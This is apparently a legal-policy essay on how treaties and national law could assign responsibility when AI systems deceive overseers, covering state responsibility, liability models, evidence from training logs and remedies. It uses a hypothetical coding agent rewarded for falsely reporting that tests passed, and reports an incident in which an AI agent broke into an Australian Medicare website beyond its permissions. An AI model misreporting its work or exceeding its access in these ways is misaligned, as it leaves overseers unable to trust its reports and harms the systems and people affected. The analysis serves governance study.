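The Future Society reported that participants at the London meeting on red lines in December 2025 called US-Chinese coordination a prerequisite for any universal red line on losing control of AI. The two governments have taken small steps, agreeing in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But at a meeting in Shenzhen that week, Trump opposed global regulation, warning that it could hamper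 innovation, while Xi called for keeping the technology under human control (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)).

Autonomous weapons are the closest thing to a test of whether states will accept binding limits on AI. Guterres had wanted negotiations toward an agreement to start in 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting them. On 21 November a conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference met under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Negotiators drafting a red line on deception in a similar forum would probably face the same difficulty and would also have to define deception.

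### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

Treaties bind the states that join them and rarely anyone else. If a company's AI agent deceived a regulator in breach of a treaty, lawyers would have to work out whether any state was responsible. Their usual guide is the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts regularly apply them. Under article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

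The Commission did not include a general requirement of fault. Unless the obligation itself refers to intention or carelessness, the intentions of the state's ministers are irrelevant. A red line would therefore distinguish between scheming, reckless and negligent developers only if its drafters wrote those distinctions in.

Attribution means treating conduct as the conduct of a state. What a private company does is normally not attributable to the state where it is based, even if the state licenses it or depends on it. The main exceptions are these:

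- Article 4 covers a state's own organs, such as an army that trains a model itself.
- Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while they are exercising it. A firm that certifies AI models on a government's behalf might qualify.
- Article 8 covers anyone who acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. An intelligence agency might, for example, order a developer to train a model that misleads treaty inspectors.
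- Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own afterwards.

Article 8 requires more than money and encouragement. The United States had financed, armed and trained the contras, a rebel force. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the contras' abuses were not American acts, because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras allegedly committed them. The contras remained responsible for what they did, and the United States for its own conduct, including the arming and training, which broke its duty not to intervene in another country.

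By the same standard, a government that subsidises an AI company or buys its models would not become responsible for the company's reward design just by doing so. The case also bears on the developer's argument that a finding must be about the training and not about what was trained. The judges condemned the training and still treated the abuses as acts of the contras. However, the contras were people a court could try, and an AI agent has no comparable standing in international law.

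A state's responsibility can also change after the event. The International Court of Justice found in 1980 that the militants who occupied the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 were not at first acting for Iran, but that Iran had broken its own duty to protect the embassy. The militants' conduct became Iran's once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and the government decided to maintain it. Similarly, if a company's agent misled foreign inspectors, the company's home state might at first answer only for poor supervision. If the government then praised the agent and kept it running, the state could have to answer for the deception itself.

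### What a careful state owes

Iran's failure to protect the embassy shows how a state can be responsible in connection with private conduct that is not its own. Many treaties require due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by private parties whom the state can regulate. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct. A surgeon, for example, must operate competently but doesn't promise that the patient will recover. A builder who promises to finish a house by June has an obligation of result, and breaks it if the house isn't finished by then, however hard everyone worked.

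The wording of a treaty doesn't always make clear which kind of obligation it contains. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies "to ensure" that the companies follow the rules. Nauru, a Pacific island state that was sponsoring one, worried that it could not afford to pay if the company caused serious damage. The International Seabed Authority asked for legal advice at Nauru's suggestion.

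The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted "to ensure" in an advisory opinion in February 2011. It held that a state sponsoring a company must do its utmost to make the company comply, which includes passing and enforcing suitable laws. The state does not have to achieve compliance in every case, and if it has done its utmost, it is not liable for damage that the company causes anyway.

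But the Chamber also held that riskier activities require a higher standard of diligence, and that measures that were once diligent may become inadequate as knowledge improves. The experiment by Wen and colleagues would therefore count against a regulator that still let developers score programs on two easy tests.

The Chamber did not think that poor countries should generally have lighter duties than rich ones. Otherwise, it warned, mining companies could set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were weakest, creating sponsoring states "of convenience". AI training would be even easier to move, because a developer can rent computers abroad and send the weights home in an afternoon. If a red line had looser standards for some states, developers would have a reason to train there.

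The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to climate change in its advisory opinion of July 2025. Most greenhouse gases come from private activity, and some states argued that they could not be responsible for that activity. The court answered that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters. The wrongful act is then the state's own failure to exercise due diligence, so the emissions need not count as acts of the state.

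The judges also found both kinds of obligation in a single treaty, the Paris Agreement. Preparing and communicating a national climate plan is an obligation of result, so a state that fails to do it is in breach. Pursuing measures to achieve the plan's aims is an obligation of conduct. Drafters of a red line on deception could do the same by requiring every state to pass a law on reward design by a fixed date, and then to use due diligence in enforcing it. Advisory opinions aren't binding, but governments and judges take them seriously as statements of the law.

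### Three ways to draft the rule

The drafting would largely determine who is in breach when a system deceives someone. Three hypothetical rules show how:

- The system rule: no system shall deceive its overseers.
- The developer rule: no developer shall train a system in ways that reward misleading evaluators.
- The state rule: each state shall ensure that no developer does so.

| Draft | Who is in breach? | When does the breach occur? | Is a state that regulated carefully liable? |
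|---|---|---|---|
| System rule | States, if they have promised the result; otherwise unclear | When an output misleads an overseer | Yes, if they have promised the result |
| Developer rule | The developer, once national law binds it | During training | Not for what the developer did |
| State rule | The state | When it fails to take reasonable steps, though perhaps only if a developer then breaks the developer rule | No |

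Treaties often bind a party other than the one named in a rule, so the system rule need not impose a duty on AI systems, even though it seems to. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, "no one shall be held in slavery", and a separate article obliges states to respect and ensure that right. The system rule would need a similar clause, since no AI system can join a treaty. Campaigners for red lines don't expect the system to answer for a breach either. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* distinguishes limits on how people use AI from limits on how AI systems behave, and even for limits on behaviour it puts the burden of proving compliance on developers.

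Everything then depends on the companion clause. Suppose each state promises that no system under its jurisdiction will deceive an overseer. Suppose also that a state has 20 developers and regulates them so well that each has only a 5 percent chance in any year of producing a system that does. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one deceptive system is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

so this careful state would be in breach in about two years out of three. If it had promised only due diligence, it might never be in breach.

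A promise that AI systems will stay within a red line could amount to a ban on most current AI. The same guest post concludes that developers of systems based on large language models probably could not prove that their systems will do so. It says these developers should therefore rethink their designs, and compares them to the would-be operator of a nuclear plant, who must prove that the plant is safe before running it. A government whose economy depends on language models would be unlikely to sign a treaty that required such a promise.

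The developer rule is easier to keep, but companies aren't normally parties to treaties. States usually deal with this by promising to legislate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, requires each state to pass criminal laws prohibiting people on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do. A developer that broke the rule would then be violating national law. Its state would breach the treaty only if it had failed to pass the law, or perhaps to enforce it.

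The developer rule also applies much earlier than the system rule, which is an advantage if the aim is prevention. A company might reward the coding agent for false test reports in March and discover the habit in April, before anyone responsible for checking the agent has relied on a report. The company would have broken the developer rule, but nobody would have broken the system rule.

Taken literally, though, the developer rule would prohibit almost all reward training. In the test-report example, auditing 60 percent of reports is enough to remove the average advantage of false ones, but the four in ten false reports that escape audit still score 1 because they mislead the evaluator. No evaluator is perfect, so a workable rule would have to prohibit only rewards that favour misleading outputs over honest ones on average, or by more than some margin. It would also need an exception for researchers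 who reward deception in order to study it. Even then, a developer that relied on audit software with an undiscovered flaw could break the rule without fault, unless the drafters added a defence of reasonable care.

Under the state rule, "ensure" would presumably mean what it meant for deep-sea mining, but it is less clear when a negligent state would be in breach. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that the duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as a state learns of a serious risk, but that a state is responsible for breaching it only if genocide happens. On that reasoning, a state could fail to supervise its AI developers for years and not be in breach until one of them rewarded deception. The drafters could avoid this by adding a duty that doesn't depend on any developer's conduct, such as setting up a regulator within a year.

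### What the definition does to the system rule

The definition of "deceive" can change what the system rule prohibits, even if the rule's wording stays the same. Under the training-history definition, the rule prohibits a system from misleading its overseers with outputs of a kind that training reinforced because they misled evaluators. A system can break that rule only if someone has first trained it in roughly the way the developer rule prohibits. Investigators would need the same training records to establish a breach of either rule, and developers would have to change the same rewards to be confident of avoiding one.

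This is probably international law's best support for the developer's argument. A government might sign the system rule believing it limits what machines do, then find that every dispute under it is about what a company did in training. Negotiators who want that outcome would do better to adopt the developer rule openly.

But the system rule would still differ from the developer rule in some cases. Suppose a hospital downloads the coding agent's weights, and the agent's false reports mislead the official who inspects the hospital's software. The hospital didn't train the agent, so it can't have broken the developer rule. Under the system rule, though, a prohibited event has happened at the hospital, and the state where the hospital operates has a reason to stop it.

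The date of training also matters, because under article 13 of the Commission's articles a state can breach an obligation only if the obligation binds it at the time of the act. If a company finished training a deceptive agent a month before the treaty came into force, the developer rule would not apply to that training. The system rule could still apply whenever the agent misled an overseer afterwards, because the prohibited event would be the output, and the training would only help classify it. Companies may use a model for years, so the developer rule alone could fail to cover many deceptive systems.

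The training-history definition also makes the system rule weakest where the rule's supporters most want protection. If a model with a hidden objective earned its rewards honestly in training and later misled its designers about its ability to build a weapon, neither the developer rule nor the redefined system rule would cover the deception, although the system rule would cover it under a behavioural definition.

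### Satellites and reactors

States have accepted stricter responsibility for a few kinds of private activity. In the 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. They compromised in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), which lets companies operate in space but makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" there, whoever carries them out. States must also authorise and continuously supervise what companies do.

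Most scholars read this as removing the usual need for attribution, so a state breaks the treaty if a company's satellite operations do, even if the state supervised the company carefully. In January 2018, the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission. The commission fined Swarm $900,000. The satellites did no known damage, but the United States could hardly have avoided responsibility for them by citing the refusal.

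The Liability Convention of 1972 added a rule that launching states must pay for damage on the ground without any proof of fault. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If there are several, the victim's state can claim the full amount from any of them. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million.

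Nuclear law makes a company liable instead. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear installation must compensate the victims of an accident without proof of fault, and victims can't sue anyone else. This rule, called channelling, protects even a supplier whose faulty valve caused the accident, although the operator can recover the money from a supplier that agreed to this in writing, or from an individual who caused the damage on purpose. The operator must carry insurance, and its liability is usually capped.

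Governments adopted channelling partly because suppliers were unwilling to build reactors abroad without protection from lawsuits. Channelling also spares victims having to find out which of a dozen companies made the mistake. Japan was outside both conventions in 2011, but its own law used the same method. After the Fukushima accident, the plant's operator, TEPCO, had to compensate the victims, and General Electric, which had designed the reactors, did not.

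Under both models, a party can be answerable without being at fault. A state may have to answer for a satellite whose launch it tried to prevent, and a nuclear operator may have to pay for an accident caused by a faulty valve that another company supplied. Neither arrangement implies that the satellite or the reactor was safe.

### One model in three countries

AI systems often involve more countries than reactors do. Suppose a company in country A trains a base model that gives false reports on 2 percent of the tasks it fails. A company in country B fine-tunes it with the rewards from the test-report example, and the rate rises to 99 percent. A company in country C then uses the resulting agent to maintain software for the electricity grid. C's safety regulator accepts a false report that all tests passed, and the grid suffers $10 million of damage.

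If each of the three countries had guaranteed compliance with the system rule within its own territory, C would be in breach, since the output misled an overseer there. That would be strange, because the agent deceived C's own regulator. The drafters could instead make each state answer for systems its companies built, but then they would have to decide whether A's company or B's built this one.

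Under the state rule, the focus would shift to B, where the rewards were given. If B had no law on reward design, or had one but never enforced it, C could claim that B had failed to use due diligence. If B had regulated carefully and the fine-tuner had hidden its records, C would have no claim against B, and C's grid company would have to sue the fine-tuner. A would probably have no case to answer, since its company gave none of the rewards. But A might have failed to use due diligence if it knew that B's developers routinely trained models this way and still let the weights go there.

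Under a rule like article VI, B would answer for the fine-tuner's breach even if it had regulated carefully. Under a rule like the Liability Convention's, if training a base model counted as launching a satellite, C could even claim the whole $10 million from A, which would then have to seek a contribution from B. A satellite's launching state remains liable after a company sells the satellite to a foreign buyer, so A would also answer for every later version of its model. This might be tolerable where the base developer controls access to the model and can withdraw it, but it would be very hard on a country whose companies publish weights for anyone to download. Such a country would have a strong reason to forbid publication.

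There is still some case for strict state responsibility. Only a few companies in a few countries train the most capable models, and they need large data centres that governments can find. In that respect they resemble the launch industry of 1967. But fine-tuning can be cheap enough for a small firm, and no state could supervise all of it continuously.

Nuclear law is hard to copy here because it is unclear who counts as the operator. The company in C is the obvious candidate, because it runs the agent and the victims can find it. But a reactor's operator controls most of what makes the reactor safe, whereas C's company never saw the rewards used in training. Channelling liability to that company would relieve the fine-tuner of the cost of its own mistake, unless a contract between them moved the cost back. Channelling liability to the fine-tuner would hold the party whose training produced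 the habit responsible, but C's victims would have to pursue a foreign company.

Under nuclear law, when one operator ships nuclear material to another, they can set in a written contract when liability passes between them, so that somebody is always liable. Developers could do the same when they transfer model weights. The base developer would be liable until the fine-tuner took over, and the fine-tuner would be liable until a deployer expressly accepted the risk, presumably after seeing how the agent had been scored.

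Insurance caps would still leave some losses uncovered. With a $5 million cap, the victims in C would have to recover half of theirs elsewhere. Like product liability, channelling also offers nothing until somebody suffers damage.

### The Medicare portal

A 2026 case shows who answers across a border when no treaty applies. On 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government released to parliament, reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions and retrieved public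 and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed an address that the Australian agency kept for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

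Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure, and described the breach in a speech at the UN (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that an Australian inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The company apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

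So Australia called a foreign company to account and does not appear to have made any claim against the United States, which would have been difficult. There is no obvious legal basis for attributing the agent's conduct to the United States, since OpenAI is a private company and nothing suggests that the American government directed the agent. Australia could have argued that the United States failed in its duty of due diligence. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. But Australia would have had to show that American officials knew, or should have known, about one internal run among billions. States also disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace, and a group of UN experts listed it among voluntary norms in 2015.

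The agent exploited a flaw in a website, but the published accounts don't describe it as lying to anyone at OpenAI about what it had done. The company overlooked the break-in for weeks, which could have happened without anyone misleading it. The accounts also don't trace the agent's behaviour to a particular reward. Australian officials could still say what the agent did and who had to explain it, without a theory of how it learned to do it.

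In November it was still unclear whether OpenAI's breach had violated any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). That month the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator and set mandatory standards, with financial penalties, for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to notify the government quickly of incidents such as "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with their intentions.

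The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to consider criminal law reforms, including a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit this offence if it developed an AI model that "engages in harmful conduct" and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove both the model's harmful conduct and the company's failure to take reasonable steps. The duty to take those steps closely resembles the due diligence that international law requires of states, but a national law would impose it directly on the developer.

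Such a law would work best against companies that want Australian customers, since they could lose business there. But an agent can reach an Australian government website even if its developer sells nothing and employs no one in Australia. Australia would then need help from the developer's home state, which may have no duty to give it without a treaty.

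## How could a breach be proved, and what should follow?

A prosecutor using the offence that Australia is considering would need evidence from inside the developer's computers to show that it had failed to take reasonable steps. A tribunal applying the training-history definition would need even more, because it would have to establish what training rewarded and why. Four kinds of record matter most:

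- The reward code, which turns each output into a score.
- The instructions that the developer gave to its evaluators, whether those were people or AI models.
- Scored samples, meaning outputs from training together with their scores. For the coding agent, the samples must include the code it wrote as well as its reports, or nobody can tell which reports were false.
- Saved versions of the model from several points in training, which engineers call checkpoints.

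No court seems to have worked out how to get from such records to a finding of deception, but the test-report example suggests a three-step method.

### Three steps with the coding agent

The investigator starts by comparing the average scores of false and honest reports on tasks that the agent failed. Suppose the logs cover a million training episodes and the agent failed 5 percent of them. Rerunning the tests on 40,000 randomly chosen episodes, at 5 cents each, would cost $2,000 and find about 2,000 failures. With the rewards in the example, the false reports would average about 0.8 and the honest ones 0.

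The developer may want to include the successful tasks too, so the tribunal would first have to decide which "kind" of output it is judging.

A difference in average scores doesn't show that the evaluator was fooled, since it may have favored short reports. The developer's own random audits can settle this, because false reports scored 1 when they went undetected and minus 1 when an audit exposed them, and the only difference was what the evaluator knew. If the developer did no audits, the investigator could send the saved reports back to the evaluator with the real test results attached. A person who had believed the reports would mark them down, but a program that counts words would give them the same scores.

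Even then, the investigator has proved only that the agent had an incentive to make false reports, not that training taught it to make them. The agent may hardly ever have made a false report in training. If the chance was one in a million on each failed task, there is a 95 percent probability that 50,000 failures produced no false reports, and training can't reinforce an output that never occurs. The investigator could still invent some false reports, submit them, and show that the evaluator would have accepted them. Or the agent may already have reported falsely on 99 percent of its failures before the developer gave it any rewards.

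An investigator can establish the history by testing the saved versions of the model. The investigator gives each version the same 1,000 tasks, all too hard for any of them, and counts the false reports. On the example's assumptions, the starting version would make about 20, and the versions saved after 5, 10, 15 and 20 rounds would make about 134, 541, 899 and 985. If the logs show that false reports scored higher than honest ones throughout those rounds, training was rewarding false reports as they became more common.

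The habit may still have spread along with something else, as the habit of following wrong suggestions did in the experiment by Soubki and colleagues. To test this, the investigator repeats the training from the starting version, replacing only the evaluator with one that checks the facts. If false reports now stay at 2 percent or below, the original evaluator's failure to check the facts made the difference. Training results vary by chance, so one repetition may not be enough.

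It matters that the retraining begins from the starting version. Retraining the finished agent would probably remove the habit too, but that would be little evidence of where the habit came from, because training can remove a habit it didn't cause.

Retraining also can't replace the check on what the evaluator knew. An evaluator that checks the facts would have prevented the habit even at the company that rewarded brevity, because it marks down any false report, however short. The tests give different results for agents with different histories:

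| How the agent got the habit | Did false reports score higher? | Do they score lower if the evaluator knows the truth? | Did they become more common in training? | Does retraining with fact checks prevent or remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator believed them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The evaluator preferred short reports | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| It had the habit before reward training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
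| It copied another agent's reports after reward training | Only if the investigator invents some | Yes | No | Probably not |

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI has used much of this procedure to investigate a harmless habit. Its models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company compared training outputs with and without these words for the same task. One reward, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, scored the outputs with the words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

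The company then tracked the words during training. They became more common by nearly the same proportion whether or not the model was instructed to be nerdy, although the reward applied only when it was. Finally, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it made both changes, its account doesn't isolate the effect of the reward the way retraining with a single change would.

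The investigation is encouraging because it shows that a developer with full access can trace a habit to a reward nobody suspected. But it was slow. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 and retired the Nerdy personality the following March. By the time it found the cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit, so it had to add an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins. False test reports are harder to find than goblins, because an investigator has to rerun the tests instead of searching for a word.

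OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which one model's outputs become training examples and strengthen the habit. A tribunal might therefore need records from several generations of models to trace a habit to the reward that started it.

### Making the developer open its records

The developer holds nearly all of this evidence. An injured customer may have a few false reports and no way of knowing how the evaluator scored similar ones. The European Union's directive on defective products offers one answer, in two articles that the legal database Lexaris reproduces in full.

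Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a compensation claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Suppose a patient is injured because the coding agent falsely reported that an insulin pump's software had passed its tests. Several more of the agent's false reports might be enough to make the claim plausible. The patient could then ask for the reward code and the scored samples. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets, and it can act to keep those secrets confidential during and after the case. It can also order a party to present evidence in an easily understood form, which should stop a developer from handing over a million raw log entries without explanation.

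Under Article 10, the claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. But the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence. It also presumes one if the claimant shows that the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Even after full disclosure, the court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

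As the law firm Taylor Wessing notes, it isn't yet clear whether judges will presume a defect after a merely technical failure to disclose or only when key information is missing. Disclosure covers evidence the developer already has, so the patient would probably get the logs and saved versions but not a new training run.

Under Article 10, if a developer keeps its logs secret, a court may presume that the agent is defective, but that presumption doesn't establish that training rewarded deception. A red line that used the training-history definition would need a further presumption, perhaps that the agent's false reports became common in training because they fooled evaluators, unless the developer's records show otherwise. Withholding records would then count as evidence about the training process as well as the agent.

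### What outsiders could see at Anthropic

When no court is involved, outsiders see only what the company lets them see. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and took no payment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented". The access included data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, and the benchmark scores of internal models.

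In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

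An investigator who has only a company's public records can miss doubts that the company recorded privately. In August, Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but found that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

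Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report in November. The company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), replying under the same title, asked the company to provide the report in confidence by 11 December, since a good reason not to publish something is not necessarily a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee.

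Byrne's distinction seems right, and the European directive depends on it. Anthropic's worry about competitors is a reason to close the courtroom, but not to withhold the evidence from the judge. Companies can also refuse all access unless the law compels them to give it. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

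METR was studying the pace of research and didn't need to prove deception. To show why a habit had spread, it would have needed both reward code and individual scored outputs, and its list of what it saw mentions neither. So even access that METR called unprecedented might not be enough for a finding of deception under a training-history definition.

### Reasons not to keep the logs

Developers have a reason to improve their evaluators if a tribunal can punish them for rewarding deception. If the penalty is $10 million, the coding agent's developer would spend an extra $15,000 on audits to avoid it. But a developer that has already trained a deceptive agent has a reason to get rid of its logs. Suppose a tribunal has an 80 percent chance of making a process finding with complete logs and a 10 percent chance without them. The expected penalty is then $8 million with the logs and $1 million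 without them, so getting rid of them saves the developer an average of $7 million.

A finding about what the agent does now is much harder to avoid in this way. Deleting the logs doesn't stop the agent from reporting success after failed tests, and anyone with access to it can test whether it does. Under the training-history definition, though, losing the logs could prevent a tribunal from calling the agent deceptive. A rule based on this definition therefore gives developers more reason to destroy evidence than a rule about behaviour.

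The obvious correction is an adverse inference, the assumption that missing evidence would have counted against the party that should have had it. If missing logs led to a finding against the developer at least 80 percent of the time, the developer in the example would gain nothing by deleting them. A separate $7 million penalty for missing logs would have the same effect.

This works only if developers have a duty to keep the logs. Without one, a developer can say that it routinely deletes old files, and this may be true. The duty needn't be expensive. If each of the million episodes takes a megabyte, they all fit on an ordinary one-terabyte disk. Saved versions of a large model need more space, but a developer could keep only one from every few rounds. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, already imposes similar duties on companies after finding fault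 with them. For example, its proposed 2026 settlement with the dating service OkCupid requires ten years of detailed records and regular compliance reports, according to HaystackID.

A tribunal that draws an adverse inference from a refusal to produce records assumes that an innocent party would have produced them. Anthropic's redactions suggest that this assumption is unreliable for AI developers, since a company that has done nothing wrong may still want to hide its training methods from competitors. A tribunal should therefore offer to examine the logs in confidence before it draws any conclusion from a refusal. A developer that still refused would have a much weaker excuse.

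Developers might also buy their training from others. If one supplier provides the practice tasks and another scores the reports, the developer may truthfully say that it has no scored samples to disclose. The European directive partly addresses this by making manufacturers liable for damage from defective components in their products. But the directive's disclosure rule covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, which may not include a supplier's files. A record-keeping duty should therefore require developers to obtain copies of the scores and instructions from their suppliers. This would add little burden, because developers must already receive the scores to train on them.

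The hardest response to prevent is developers choosing not to look for problems. If nobody had read the audits, the developer whose manager ignored an engineer's warning would have looked careless rather than reckless. METR has acknowledged that disclosure rules may encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's summary of a 2025 post. Among other measures, it suggests that companies share some information only with governments or trusted intermediaries.

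Record-keeping also helps here, because an investigator can run tests on saved code that the developer never checked. It helps much less when an expert needs hours to check each piece of work. In those cases, a rule could require developers to test their evaluators with planted false reports and record the results. A developer that skipped the test would then be in breach, regardless of what its agent had learned.

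Leniency for developers that report their own problems might also help, but the discount would have to be large. A developer that never looks for problems and has a 10 percent chance of a $10 million penalty expects to pay $1 million. One that looks and reports what it finds is certain to be penalised, so it saves money only if leniency cuts the penalty below $1 million. If better records raised the chance of detection to 50 percent, a discount of just over half would be enough.

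### What to do about the model

A process finding alone wouldn't stop the coding agent from making false reports. If customers give it 10,000 tasks a day and it fails 5 percent of them, it will still make 495 false reports a day while its developer pays the penalty and plans better audits for the agent's successor.

American regulators have dealt with a similar problem by ordering companies to delete models. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever, had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a settlement the agency finalised in 2021, the company had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photos and videos. The law firm Weil notes that the order covered anything developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information and imposed twenty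 years of reporting and compliance duties.

Mintz (2024), another law firm, reports that the FTC first used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had illegally collected data from Facebook users, and that it gave Everalbum ninety days to comply. Before then, the FTC had punished companies for how they got their data but let them keep what they built with it. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order an "important course correction". JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reports that Chopra contrasted it with the cases of Google and Facebook, which were fined $170 million and $5 billion but did not have to give up their algorithms.

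The Everalbum case is probably the closest precedent for acting against a model because of its training history. The FTC objected to how the company had obtained the photos, and didn't have to show that the models recognised faces badly. A rival that trained equally good models on photos from people who had agreed could have kept its models. The wrongdoing was the company's, but the order still required it to destroy the models.

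The FTC may be moving away from deletion as a remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". The OkCupid settlement, announced the same day, required neither deletion nor payment. The dating service had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in 2014. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai deleted the photos and the models trained on them after the settlement, although the FTC hadn't accused it of anything. Nobody knows whether other models derived from them still exist elsewhere.

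For the coding agent, deleting everything would usually be excessive. A developer that had saved the starting version could return to it and retrain with better audits, keeping whatever the model had learned before the faulty rewards. Saved versions are therefore useful to developers as well as investigators, and a tribunal could encourage developers to keep them by ordering full deletion only when no clean version exists. The tribunal should also keep a sealed copy of the deceptive agent, since deleting every copy would destroy the evidence for any appeal.

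An order that covered models built "in part" on the agent could reach many later models. If the developer had used the agent's reports as training examples for its next model, as OpenAI did with outputs that often mentioned goblins, that model might have to be deleted too. It would make more sense to first test whether the next model had picked up the agent's habit of deception.

Product recalls are a more familiar remedy. When a carmaker discovers that a model's brakes can fail, it recalls the cars whether or not its engineers were careless. Volkswagen, whose engineers had acted deliberately, agreed in 2016 to buy back about 475,000 American diesels, or modify them if regulators approved a repair. It was penalized separately for its conduct. Under Article 7 of the European directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider any recall, among other circumstances.

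That could make a developer reluctant to withdraw a bad agent, for fear of providing evidence against itself. The same article reduces this worry slightly, since a product isn't defective just because its maker later releases a better one or an update. A developer that runs its agent on its own computers can withdraw it from every customer at once, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o, but a developer that has published the weights can only ask people to stop using them.

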